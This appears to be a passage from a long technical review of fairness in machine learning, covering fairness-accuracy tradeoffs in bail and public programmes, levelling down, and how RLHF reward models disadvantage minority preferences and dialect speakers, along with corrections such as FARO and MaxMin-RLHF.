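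Accuracy can be the wrong measure even when the labels are correct. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A model that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but finds nobody who is ill. A correction that finds more cases but causes some false alarms would make the model less accurate and far more useful.

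### A substantial cost in bail decisions

Equity can reduce accuracy when the label is good and the organisation has no better information. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated this loss for decisions about whether to detain people before trial. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County and trained a model, without race as an input, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years.

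As in the diabetes screening example, the most effective rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. The researchers compared it with three rules that satisfy a fairness constraint. All four rules detain 30% of defendants. In the table, "lower-risk" detainees are people whom the single threshold would have released.

| Constraint | Lower-risk people among detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
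|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold detains Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants, 40% compared with 18%. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

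These estimates use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider this less of a problem for violent crimes than for minor offences, and cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matched victims' reports. If police missed more violence by white defendants, the constraints would probably do less harm than the table suggests. If police were more likely to arrest white offenders, as Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues found for robbery and assault, the constraints would probably do more harm.

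A court can also change the decision itself. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, so that fewer people in both groups would be wrongly detained, or replacing jail with supervision, which would make each mistake less harmful.

### A negligible cost in four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They studied programmes with too few places for everyone who might benefit:

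- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, wanted to inspect the rental buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support pupils at risk of dropping out, and the researchers looked for the 10,000 at highest risk in one region.
- In a hypothetical programme based on public data, a crowdfunding charity would help 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their funding goals.

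The original models identified a much larger share of the people or projects at risk in some groups than in others. In Johnson County, for example, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers set a threshold for each group to equalise these rates without changing the number of places, then tested the thresholds on later data. The gaps narrowed considerably, and the share of selected cases that were truly at risk changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

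A more elaborate method, which chose the best model for each group separately, was no more accurate. It also did less to close the gap for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up about 11% of the cases. With so few cases, a model can by chance look better than it is.

The loss of accuracy was small, probably because people just below a high threshold are nearly as likely to be at risk as those just above it. Suppose a programme moves 50 of its 500 places from group A to group B. If the people who lose places have a 50% chance of being at risk and those who gain them have a 46% chance, the programme reaches two fewer people at risk, and its precision falls by 0.4 percentage points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when there are more places to fill or when the inputs predict risk much less well for one group.

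The bail study involved detaining 30% of people and imposed different constraints, so a larger loss of accuracy isn't surprising. The two studies also report the loss on different scales, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose 100 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and detaining 300 people prevents 60 of these crimes. A 9% increase in the remaining 40 crimes is 3.6 more crimes. On the scale Rodolfa and colleagues used, the same change is a fall in precision from 20% to 18.8%, or 1.2 points. Whether that is negligible depends on how bad each additional error is. Releasing the wrong person may lead to an assault, which is worse than the afternoon wasted on an unnecessary housing inspection.

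Both studies rely on imperfect labels. Returning to jail is only a proxy for needing mental health care, and it depends on policing, so the Johnson County programme's precision is weak evidence of whether it reached the people with the greatest need.

### Who gains and who loses

An unchanged average can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined these effects in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, using eight correction methods on 44 tasks built from five tabular datasets and four types of model. The table shows averages for three of the methods on the 32 tasks that compared two groups. A positive prediction is the favourable one, such as good credit.

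| Method | TPR, advantaged group | TPR, disadvantaged group | FPR, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.4% | 60.5% | 22.9% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% | 26.7% |
| Adjusting predictions for equalized odds | 66.0% | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Adding artificial cases and removing suspect labels | 66.9% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

Across the 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%, while the advantaged group's fell in 52% and rose in 7%. All eight methods showed this pattern. Larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses for the advantaged group.

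Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and worry that it will make people resist corrections. So they applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged group and left everyone else's predictions alone. The disadvantaged group did about as well as before, the advantaged group kept its original results, and overall accuracy was about the same in 28 of the 32 tasks. The drawback was a wider gap in selection rates in half the tasks. This version also selected about one percentage point more of the population than the ordinary version.

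For a service that covers 1,000 people, one percentage point is ten more places. If the service can pay for them, it can help group B without taking anything from group A. If the number of places is fixed, any algorithm that gives more places to group B must give fewer to group A.

### Levelling down

*Levelling down* closes a gap by serving the better-served group worse without benefiting anyone else. It differs from taking a place from one group to give it to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate levelling down with a cancer screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop cancer, and the clinic has no limit on how many people it can scan.

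| Thresholds | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Cancers missed | Unnecessary scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Lower for B | 80 | 70 | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| Lower for B, higher for A | 70 | 70 | 60 | 110 | 170 |
| Much lower for B | 80 | 80 | 40 | 220 | 260 |

If the clinic lowers B's threshold, it finds ten more cancers. Raising A's threshold as well closes the remaining gap, but only because the clinic then misses ten cancers in A that it would otherwise have found, and nobody in B benefits.

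Training under a fairness constraint would nevertheless produce the third row. Equal opportunity requires the two groups' rates to be equal but does not set their level. The third and fourth rows both satisfy it, and the third has far fewer errors. In general, changing the least confident predictions in both groups closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy, because those predictions are the most likely to be wrong anyway. Improving only the worse-served group soon requires changing more confident predictions.

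The error totals in this example give a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan equal weight. If a missed cancer counted as much as ten unnecessary scans, the fourth row would have a lower total than the third (620 against 710). Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of limiting the difference between groups. Requiring the clinic to find at least 80% of cancers in each group would exclude the third row and allow the fourth.

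To see how often corrections make results worse for the better-served group, researchers ran introductory examples from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two popular software toolkits. The corrections improved results for the worse-served group but worsened them for the better-served group. Reporting only the gap between the groups would hide that decline, so an organisation should publish each group's rates before and after a correction.

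Image recognition has produced more extreme cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Chen and colleagues link this to large image models memorising their training pictures. They didn't find the same effect in tabular data, where the models still had an average training error of 9%.

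#### Three ways to judge it

Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer the third row of the table to the second, because the third row has no gap. The levelling-down objection to egalitarianism is that it seems wrong to count a change as an improvement in any respect when it harms some people and helps nobody. An egalitarian can reply that equality is one value among several, and that finding ten more cancers matters more here.

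Another view gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On this view, almost nothing favours the change from the second row to the third, because it does not benefit group B. Someone who cares only about total welfare would also reject the change, unless avoiding 20 unnecessary scans was worth missing ten cancers.

These views disagree more about transfers. Suppose the clinic has a fixed number of scans and could find 10 more cancers in B by missing 12 in A. This would reduce total welfare but make the groups more equal. Giving priority to the worst-off might justify it if people in B were generally poorer or in worse health. But a person in A whose cancer goes undetected is also very badly off, so applying this view to individuals requires knowing more than which group each patient belongs to.

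Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down is rarely justified in practice. The case for it is strongest when people compete. If a job advertisement reaches many men and few women, showing it to fewer men may improve the chances of the women who apply, even if no additional women see it. But in cancer screening, missing one patient's cancer doesn't help other patients.

### Effects over time

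A correction can also harm the people it selects. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points, and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The lender gains £100 from each repaid loan and loses £400 from each default, so it wants to lend only to people whose chance of repayment is above 80%.

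In a group of 100 people, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. The table shows how the group's average score changes if the lender lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in credit score |
|---|---|
| 10%, the lender's own choice | +3.5 points |
| 30% | +6.0 points |
| 60% | −1.5 points |

If a fairness constraint raises a group's approval rate from 10% to 30%, the group benefits more than without the constraint. But if the lender has to match another group's 60% approval rate, so many people default that the first group's average credit score falls. Those who default may then find it harder to borrow.

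*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model of this kind and shows that common fairness criteria don't generally lead to improvement over time, and can harm a group in cases where an unconstrained lender would not. It also shows that some kinds of measurement error make the criteria more likely to help. In the example, if the lender had underestimated the 30 extra borrowers at the 60% approval rate, and they really had a 75% chance of repaying, the average score would rise by 9.8 points.

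The model leaves out what people do with the money. A loan may pay for training or a business, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that lending more to minorities might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth and make up for past under-investment. The risk also depends on how much harm it does to select someone by mistake. Being left with a debt and a worse credit record after failing to repay a loan is more harmful than losing an hour to an unnecessary appointment.

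## How reward models learned from human preferences disadvantage groups

The systems in the earlier sections predict something an organisation has recorded, such as a cost or an arrest. Developers of language models usually have no record of which answers are good, so they ask people to compare answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. They then use its scores to train the language model. This process can disadvantage a group because few of the people comparing answers share its preferences, or because the reward model gives different scores when a text uses the group's dialect or mentions its members.

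### From comparisons to rewards

The usual procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe it in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people known as annotators choose the better answer in each pair. Developers train a reward model on these choices.
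3. Developers train the language model, now called the *policy*, to write answers that earn high rewards. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model of the first step.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that an annotator's choice depends on the difference between two rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(annotator chooses answer 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

When two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Because only differences between rewards affect these chances, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of them, so rewards for different prompts can't be compared directly.

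The reward model's prediction is a proxy for an annotator's choice, which is itself a proxy for what is good for the user. Either proxy can be wrong. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An older model scored the correct answer above a wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, scored it above the wrong one less often when it was padded.

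### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose a language model has 800 users in group A, who always prefer long answers, and 200 in group B, who always prefer short ones. The annotators are a fair sample of the users, so 80% of them choose the long answer. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices when

r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

The difference would also be 1.39 if everyone mildly preferred the long answer and chose it four times out of five. The reward model is trained without information about who made each choice, so it can't distinguish disagreement between people from a mild preference they all share. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that training on pooled comparisons reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons.

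A policy that only maximises the reward always writes the long answer, which suits everyone in A and nobody in B. Researchers call this *preference collapse*, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it harms groups under-represented in the data the most.

The penalty in the third step softens this result. It is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model, and the best policy under it is

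P(answer) ∝ P(answer under the starting model) × e^(reward / β)

If the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, the odds of a long answer become 4^(1/β).

| β | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | 99.9999% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this power law and describes exponents of 10 or 100, at which the minority's preference almost disappears. It reaches the same result for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

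*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that on questions of opinion, a policy should give each answer as often as annotators prefer it, as in the first row. That preserves variety but doesn't match answers to individual users. A user in B would get a short answer only one time in five, and a user in A would get an unwanted short answer just as often. Overall, 68% of answers would suit the person who asked, compared with 80% if every answer were long.

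The example so far assumes representative annotators. If B made up a fifth of the users but only 5% of the annotators, the difference in rewards would rise to ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. With β at 1, the policy would write short answers 5% of the time instead of 20%. Recruiting more annotators from B would correct the underrepresentation, but the reward model would still average preferences across groups.

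### A lower bound on the loss

Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much a group loses. They compare the policy trained on the pooled reward with the best policy for that group alone, and judge both by the group's own reward. For a group u, they state that

loss for u ≥ λ / (64β²L) × ε(1 − η) / D²

Here η is the group's share of the comparisons, and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their chances of choosing a given answer. With more than two, it is the distance from group u to some other group j, minus the largest distance from j to any of the remaining groups. D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, λ measures how varied those features are, and L depends on the smallest probability the policy gives to any answer.

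The important part of the bound is ε(1 − η). In the example, ε is 1, so the product is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. These are also the distances between each group's choices and the pooled choices, because everyone in A and nobody in B chooses the long answer, compared with 80% of all annotators. The bound is therefore higher for smaller and more distinctive groups. It is also higher when the penalty is weak.

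The constants are less reliable than the direction. The proof squares the difference between the pooled reward and the group's own, but the published formula leaves ε(1 − η) unsquared, which makes the stated minimum too large. The theorem also assumes that:

- each group's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features;
- the data are unlimited;
- one group stands out as the most distant from another;
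- the policy is the best one possible under the penalty and gives every answer at least some minimum probability.

Real reward models are neural networks trained on limited data, so the formula can't predict the loss in a particular system.

Chakraborty and colleagues use the term "impossibility result" for the finding that a single reward cannot fit two groups that choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt. A system can still serve both groups if it can identify who is asking and answer each group differently. Some groups have preferences that differ but don't conflict. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A review can easily be both, but GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted after it was trained on the pooled choices.

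In a second experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences. One group wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could understand. The table shows how often the reward model agreed with each group's choices. Guessing would give 50%.

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
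|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a majority of only two to one, the reward model was already no better than guessing at the minority's preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on these rewards and on rewards for two other pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with the answers the model gave before this training. By the minority's standards, policies trained on equal groups won 52% to 54% of the comparisons, and those trained on a ratio of ten to one won 45% or 46%. The test was small, but the win rate fell by a similar amount in all three pairs.

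### Opinions that rewards fit poorly

Outside such simulations, researchers rarely know what each group of users wants from a language model, but surveys record what groups think about politics, science and personal relationships. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven publicly available reward models to score the answers to survey questions and converted the scores into percentages. It then compared these with the percentages of people who gave each answer, and rated the match on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main survey data covered 493 questions and 60 American groups, which overlap because they are defined by 12 characteristics such as age, income and religion.

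How well a reward model matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model. In a second dataset, of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the models' match with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by how well a model matched them varied much less. Across the seven models, the average correlation between rankings of the survey groups was 0.67, and for income groups it was 0.91. Independent mistakes by the models' developers would not produce such similar rankings.

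The rewards fitted the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education best, which might surprise people worried about privileged annotators. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The method may explain part of this. A reward model that gave every option the same score would produce an even split, which is closest to the opinions of divided groups. People with strong political views probably agree with each other more, so they would rank low even if the model had no political leaning.

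Telling the reward model which group to answer for barely helped. Elle tried three ways of describing the group in the prompt, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. Specifying who is asking removes the theoretical obstacle to serving groups that disagree, but these models made little use of the information. Most of the results date from 2024, and newer reward models may do better.

### Lower scores for a group's way of writing

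A reward model can also score answers wrongly because of their dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated all the texts from mainstream American English into the dialect, using rules its speakers had checked.

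All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often after translation from mainstream English into the dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. Some of the new errors concerned safety. For a prompt asking for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but the answer revealing the PIN higher in the dialect.

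The models also gave translated answers lower scores overall. The effect sizes (the average difference relative to the spread) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, so most were medium or large. But the result didn't hold for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of tweets and other informal texts, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The comparison is imperfect because these texts came without the prompts that reward models normally receive. Still, it suggests that some of the penalty was for awkward translation. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of the translated spelling at only 3 out of 5.

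Even if reward models do penalize answers in African American Language, the penalty may not harm the people who speak it. The models gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues object that this treats white speech as the norm, but they also cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy and less appropriate than one that used standard English. Many speakers may want a language model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

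Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, comes closer to that situation by changing only the question. Each problem in mathematics, logic, planning or algorithms exists in both standard English and the dialect, and Elle paired both versions with the same correct answer. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to the two versions, but the direction varied:

- On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems (by 0.43) and for the dialect on planning (by 0.14) and logic (by 0.08). The difference in mathematics was not significant. All the effect sizes were 0.25 or less.
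- A reward model built on a basic version of Llama 8B favoured standard English by 0.41. One built on a version that had been trained to follow instructions favoured the dialect by 0.19.
- Single words and word fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard English.

A consistent prejudice against dialect words would not produce this pattern. Because the biases vary, they are also hard to correct with a fixed adjustment. Adding points for the dialect would help on one kind of problem and overcompensate on another.

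Differences in writing other than dialect also affect rewards. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested reward models on texts by experts from different groups and found statistically significant unfairness in every model. Models that performed better overall tended to be fairer.

### Different rewards for the same answer

The clearest test of bias keeps the answer fixed and changes only the identity mentioned in the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is Black or white, or female or male. They kept 1,737 pairs in which the person's identity should make no difference, such as requests for cooking instructions. The person described is often the user but can be someone else, such as a patient.

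A language model wrote 16 answers for each prompt. The researchers then used a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score each answer under both versions of the prompt, and excluded answers that mentioned race or gender.

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of answers that scored higher under it | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Advantage for answers written for that prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
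| Advantage for answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

If identity did not affect the score, all the advantages would be zero. The last two rows also differ from each other, so the reward model does more than add a fixed amount for white people and men. It also gives answers a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender under the prompt they were written for, even though none of them mentions the characteristic.

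An earlier study, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), found a bias in the opposite direction. The researchers trained reward models on public data, then added a statement of identity to the start of the answer instead of changing the prompt. In a model trained on legal advice from Reddit, answers beginning "I am a woman" scored higher than otherwise identical answers beginning "I am a man" in 90% of comparisons, and "I am black" scored higher than "I am white" in 79%. When only the worse of two answers began with "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from about 79%.

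Adding any of these statements raised the score, so the model may have been responding partly to personal-sounding advice. A chatbot would also have no reason to start an answer this way. But Kumar and colleagues found large biases with all seven underlying language models they tried, and concluded that the models learned them from the preference data. The two studies differ in so many ways that the direction of bias in one is weak evidence of the direction in the other, so a developer would have to test the particular reward model in use.

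A user's psychological state, as well as their identity, can affect a reward. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that reward models score identical answers differently depending on whether the user seems, for example, vulnerable or confident.

### Whether biased rewards lead to worse answers

A lower reward for a group's prompts doesn't by itself make the answers worse, because training compares answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above their average more likely.

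| | Prompt in mainstream English | Prompt in a dialect, all rewards lower | Prompt in a dialect, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the good answer | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reward of the poor answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Answer that training encourages | Good | Good | Poor |

The penalty in the second column has no effect. Only the third column harms the group. For the same reason, the average advantage of about 0.24 that Demir and colleagues found for white and male prompts cancels out in training, but the bonus for answers written for a particular prompt remains and encourages the policy to answer the two prompts differently.

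Demir and colleagues tested whether training with a reward model makes a language model's answers depend more on people's identity. They started with a model of 4 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned only on conversations that mention no people, and trained it with GRPO and the Skywork reward model. Its answers to other prompts then earned higher rewards, but changing the race or gender of the person described altered more of its yes-or-no decisions than before. Three other language models, acting as judges, also rated its answers as less consistent across identities in substance, tone and assumptions about people's abilities, and as worse at avoiding needless remarks about identity.

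The researchers took answers written for one group, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and scored them under a second group's prompt. Before training, the swapped answers scored about as well as answers written for the second group, but after training they scored lower. The policy had apparently learned to tailor its answers to each group in ways that raised their reward, which may help explain the disparity.

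This is the most direct evidence that a biased reward model can pass its bias on to a policy. It comes from one small policy and one reward model, and it is stronger evidence that the groups' answers diverged than of which group got worse ones. The experiment also didn't include an unbiased reward model for comparison, so other effects of training may explain some of the change. When the researchers altered the rewards to discourage such differences, the bias grew more slowly, which suggests that the rewards were partly responsible.

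Language models serve speakers of African American Language worse than speakers of standard English, but part of this disadvantage arises before any reward model is involved. In Elle's tests, the dialect versions of problems lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average across nine models, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 1.2 points or less. Larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also did worse on the dialect. Models that had learned only to predict text were already markedly worse at predicting the dialect than standard English. Elle trained no models, so the study couldn't measure how much reward training adds to the disadvantage.

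The loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured is a better sign of harm than low scores, because it means that the reward model sometimes scores the worse of two answers higher. Training a policy on those rewards would push it towards the worse answer in about four more pairs per hundred. However, the researchers translated the answers as well as the prompts, and most users who write in the dialect probably receive answers in mainstream English. The reward model may make fewer of these mistakes when only the prompt is in the dialect.

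*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that language models were less accurate for people described as having little education or limited English, and least accurate for those with both. The paper suggests that human preference data may encourage this, but does not test the idea.

An experiment could settle the question for dialects. Researchers would train two copies of the same policy, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that ranks answers equally well whichever dialect the prompt is in. They would then ask speakers of the dialect being studied to use both. Measuring accuracy alone would miss part of the harm, since Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which speakers of African American Language describe switching to mainstream English before addressing a machine. People who switch may get answers as good as anyone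 else's, but they have to do extra work to get them.

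## Correcting reward models and the systems trained on them

A reward model can score answers differently depending on who is asking when that should make no difference, such as by scoring the same answer higher for a man than for a woman. Its scores can also fail to reflect what a group wants, for example when training averages the preferences of people who like long answers with those of people who like short ones. Correcting the first problem means treating groups alike, and correcting the second means treating them differently, so fixing one can make the other worse. Developers can change the reward model itself, how training combines several groups' rewards, or how the policy learns from those rewards.

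### Constraining the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the Lagrangian method to reward models. Their method, FARO, minimises

loss on annotators' choices + λ × (gap between groups − tolerance)

and adjusts λ during training. The gap depends on the probability that the reward model gives to the answer each annotator actually chose. FARO averages this probability within each group and can compare the averages in three ways:

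- *Demographic parity* requires similar averages in all groups.
- *Equalized odds* requires similar averages among the comparisons the reward model ranks correctly, and separately among those it ranks wrongly.
- *Counterfactual fairness* requires similar averages among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

These names don't have their usual meanings here. Demographic parity normally doesn't depend on the correct outcome, but this version uses the annotators' choices, so it is closer to requiring equal accuracy. The counterfactual version compares different people of the same age rather than the same person with a different identity.

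FARO limits the number of comparisons by comparing every group with one reference group. Three genders and three kinds of employment make nine groups and 36 possible pairs, but FARO needs only eight comparisons. If every group is within 5 points of the reference group, no two groups can differ by more than 10 points.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. Set all the multipliers to zero.
2. Train a reward model from a random starting point until the total above almost stops falling.
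3. Measure the gaps, and raise or lower the multipliers accordingly.
4. Repeat the training and measuring, then average the parameters of the models from all rounds.

The last step, averaging the models' parameters, is questionable because the proof that the averaged model nearly satisfies the constraint relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. Two networks trained from different starting points can make similar predictions with very different parameters, and a network that averages their parameters may work worse than either. The reductions method avoids this problem by choosing one of its models at random.

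The constraint also can't help when groups have opposite preferences and the reward model isn't given the user's group. In the earlier example with long and short answers, a reward model trained on the pooled choices gives an average probability of 80% to the answers group A chose and 20% to those group B chose. It can close this gap only by giving both answers the same reward, which makes both averages 50%, but then the reward no longer favors either length. A reward model that is given the user's group can predict both groups' choices. FARO allows this, using either recorded characteristics or a language model's prediction from the prompt.

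#### What the tests measured

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a set of comparisons with information about the annotators' backgrounds. They also used BBQ, a test with questions about people from different groups. The text of its ambiguous questions doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is that nobody can tell. The bias score measures how far a model falls back on stereotypes instead. The table shows the results with the demographic parity constraint.

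| Language model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

The equalized odds constraint reduced bias much less, to 12.96 for Gemma and about 10.9 for the other two.

Choi and colleagues use the original language models as the baseline, not ordinary reward models trained on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from the new training data rather than the constraint. The test also measures stereotypes about people mentioned in a question, not how well a system serves each group of users. Choi and colleagues report that the gaps targeted by the constraints shrank, but they don't give each group's accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the worse-served groups gained or the better-served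 groups lost.

#### From a fair reward to a fair policy

In these tests, the reward model picked the answers itself. To connect the constraint to a trained policy, Choi and colleagues offer a theorem that the gap for a policy trained on a FARO reward is at most the gap for one trained on an ordinary reward, plus a small slack. In the proof, they assert without derivation that a smaller gap in the reward model always produces a smaller gap in the policy.

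A simple example contradicts it. Suppose each prompt has one good and one poor answer, the starting model gives each half the time, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight β of 0.25. After training, the model's odds of giving the good answer equal the reward model's odds in favour of that answer, raised to the fourth power.

| | Reward model's probability for the good answer, A / B | Policy's share of good answers, A / B |
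|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 90% / 75% | 99.98% / 98.8% |
| Reward with a smaller gap | 65% / 60% | 92.2% / 83.5% |

The gap in the reward model falls from 15 points to 5, but the gap in the policy rises from 1.2 points to 8.7. Under the theorem, the policy's gap could be at most 6.2 points, even with a slack of 5 points. Strong optimisation turns a confident ranking into near certainty for both groups, so a small gap between uncertain rewards can produce a less fair policy than a large gap between confident ones. A developer therefore has to test the policy as well as the reward model, although this example doesn't show that FARO makes policies less fair in practice.

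Choi and colleagues also prove that, for any reward, fair or not, training can increase the policy's gap by at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. A divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 20 percentage points. A divergence of 0.5 allows 100 points, so the bound no longer limits the increase.

### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Group DRO protects a small group from the average by training for the largest loss. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. It learns a separate reward for each group and looks for the policy with the highest value of

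min(average reward in A, average reward in B)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If the annotators' groups weren't recorded, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats. In a simulation with two groups, this put every annotator in the correct group after four rounds. At each step of policy training, the method then finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy on that group's reward.

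In the earlier film review experiment, the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested MaxMin on the three pairs of groups that GPT-4 simulated. Judged by the standards of the group that was the minority in the earlier tests, MaxMin's answers beat the starting model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons. Policies trained on pooled choices had won 45% or 46% of comparisons when the majority group was ten times as large as the minority.

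However, MaxMin seems to have learned its rewards from groups of equal size. Policies trained on pooled choices from equal groups had win rates of 52% to 54%, so MaxMin's advantage in a like-for-like comparison is 2 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The method also compares rewards from different models, which may not share a scale. If every reward in B's model happened to be 10 higher, B would never count as the group with the lowest reward. A developer can avoid this by measuring how much each group's average reward has risen since the start of training.

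#### The worst-group result with 800 and 200 users

The example with long and short answers shows what MaxMin does when preferences conflict. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a user who gets their preferred length and 0 otherwise, and ignore the penalty. If the policy gives long answers with probability s, the expected value is s for A and 1 − s for B. MaxMin maximizes the smaller of the two, so it sets s to one half.

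| Policy | Answers that suit A | Answers that suit B | Answers that suit the person asking, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Long 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Long half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The length each person prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The worst-group policy gives 100 people in B a suitable answer but makes the answer worse for 400 people in A. It would do the same if B had only one member, because the objective ignores group size. When the system can find out which length a person wants, it can avoid this tradeoff.

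Worst-group training is more useful when a compromise exists. If a long answer with a summary at the top suited 70% of each group, worst-group training would produce it. Training for the average would still produce long answers without the summary, because those suit 80% of users.

### Learning from what groups have in common

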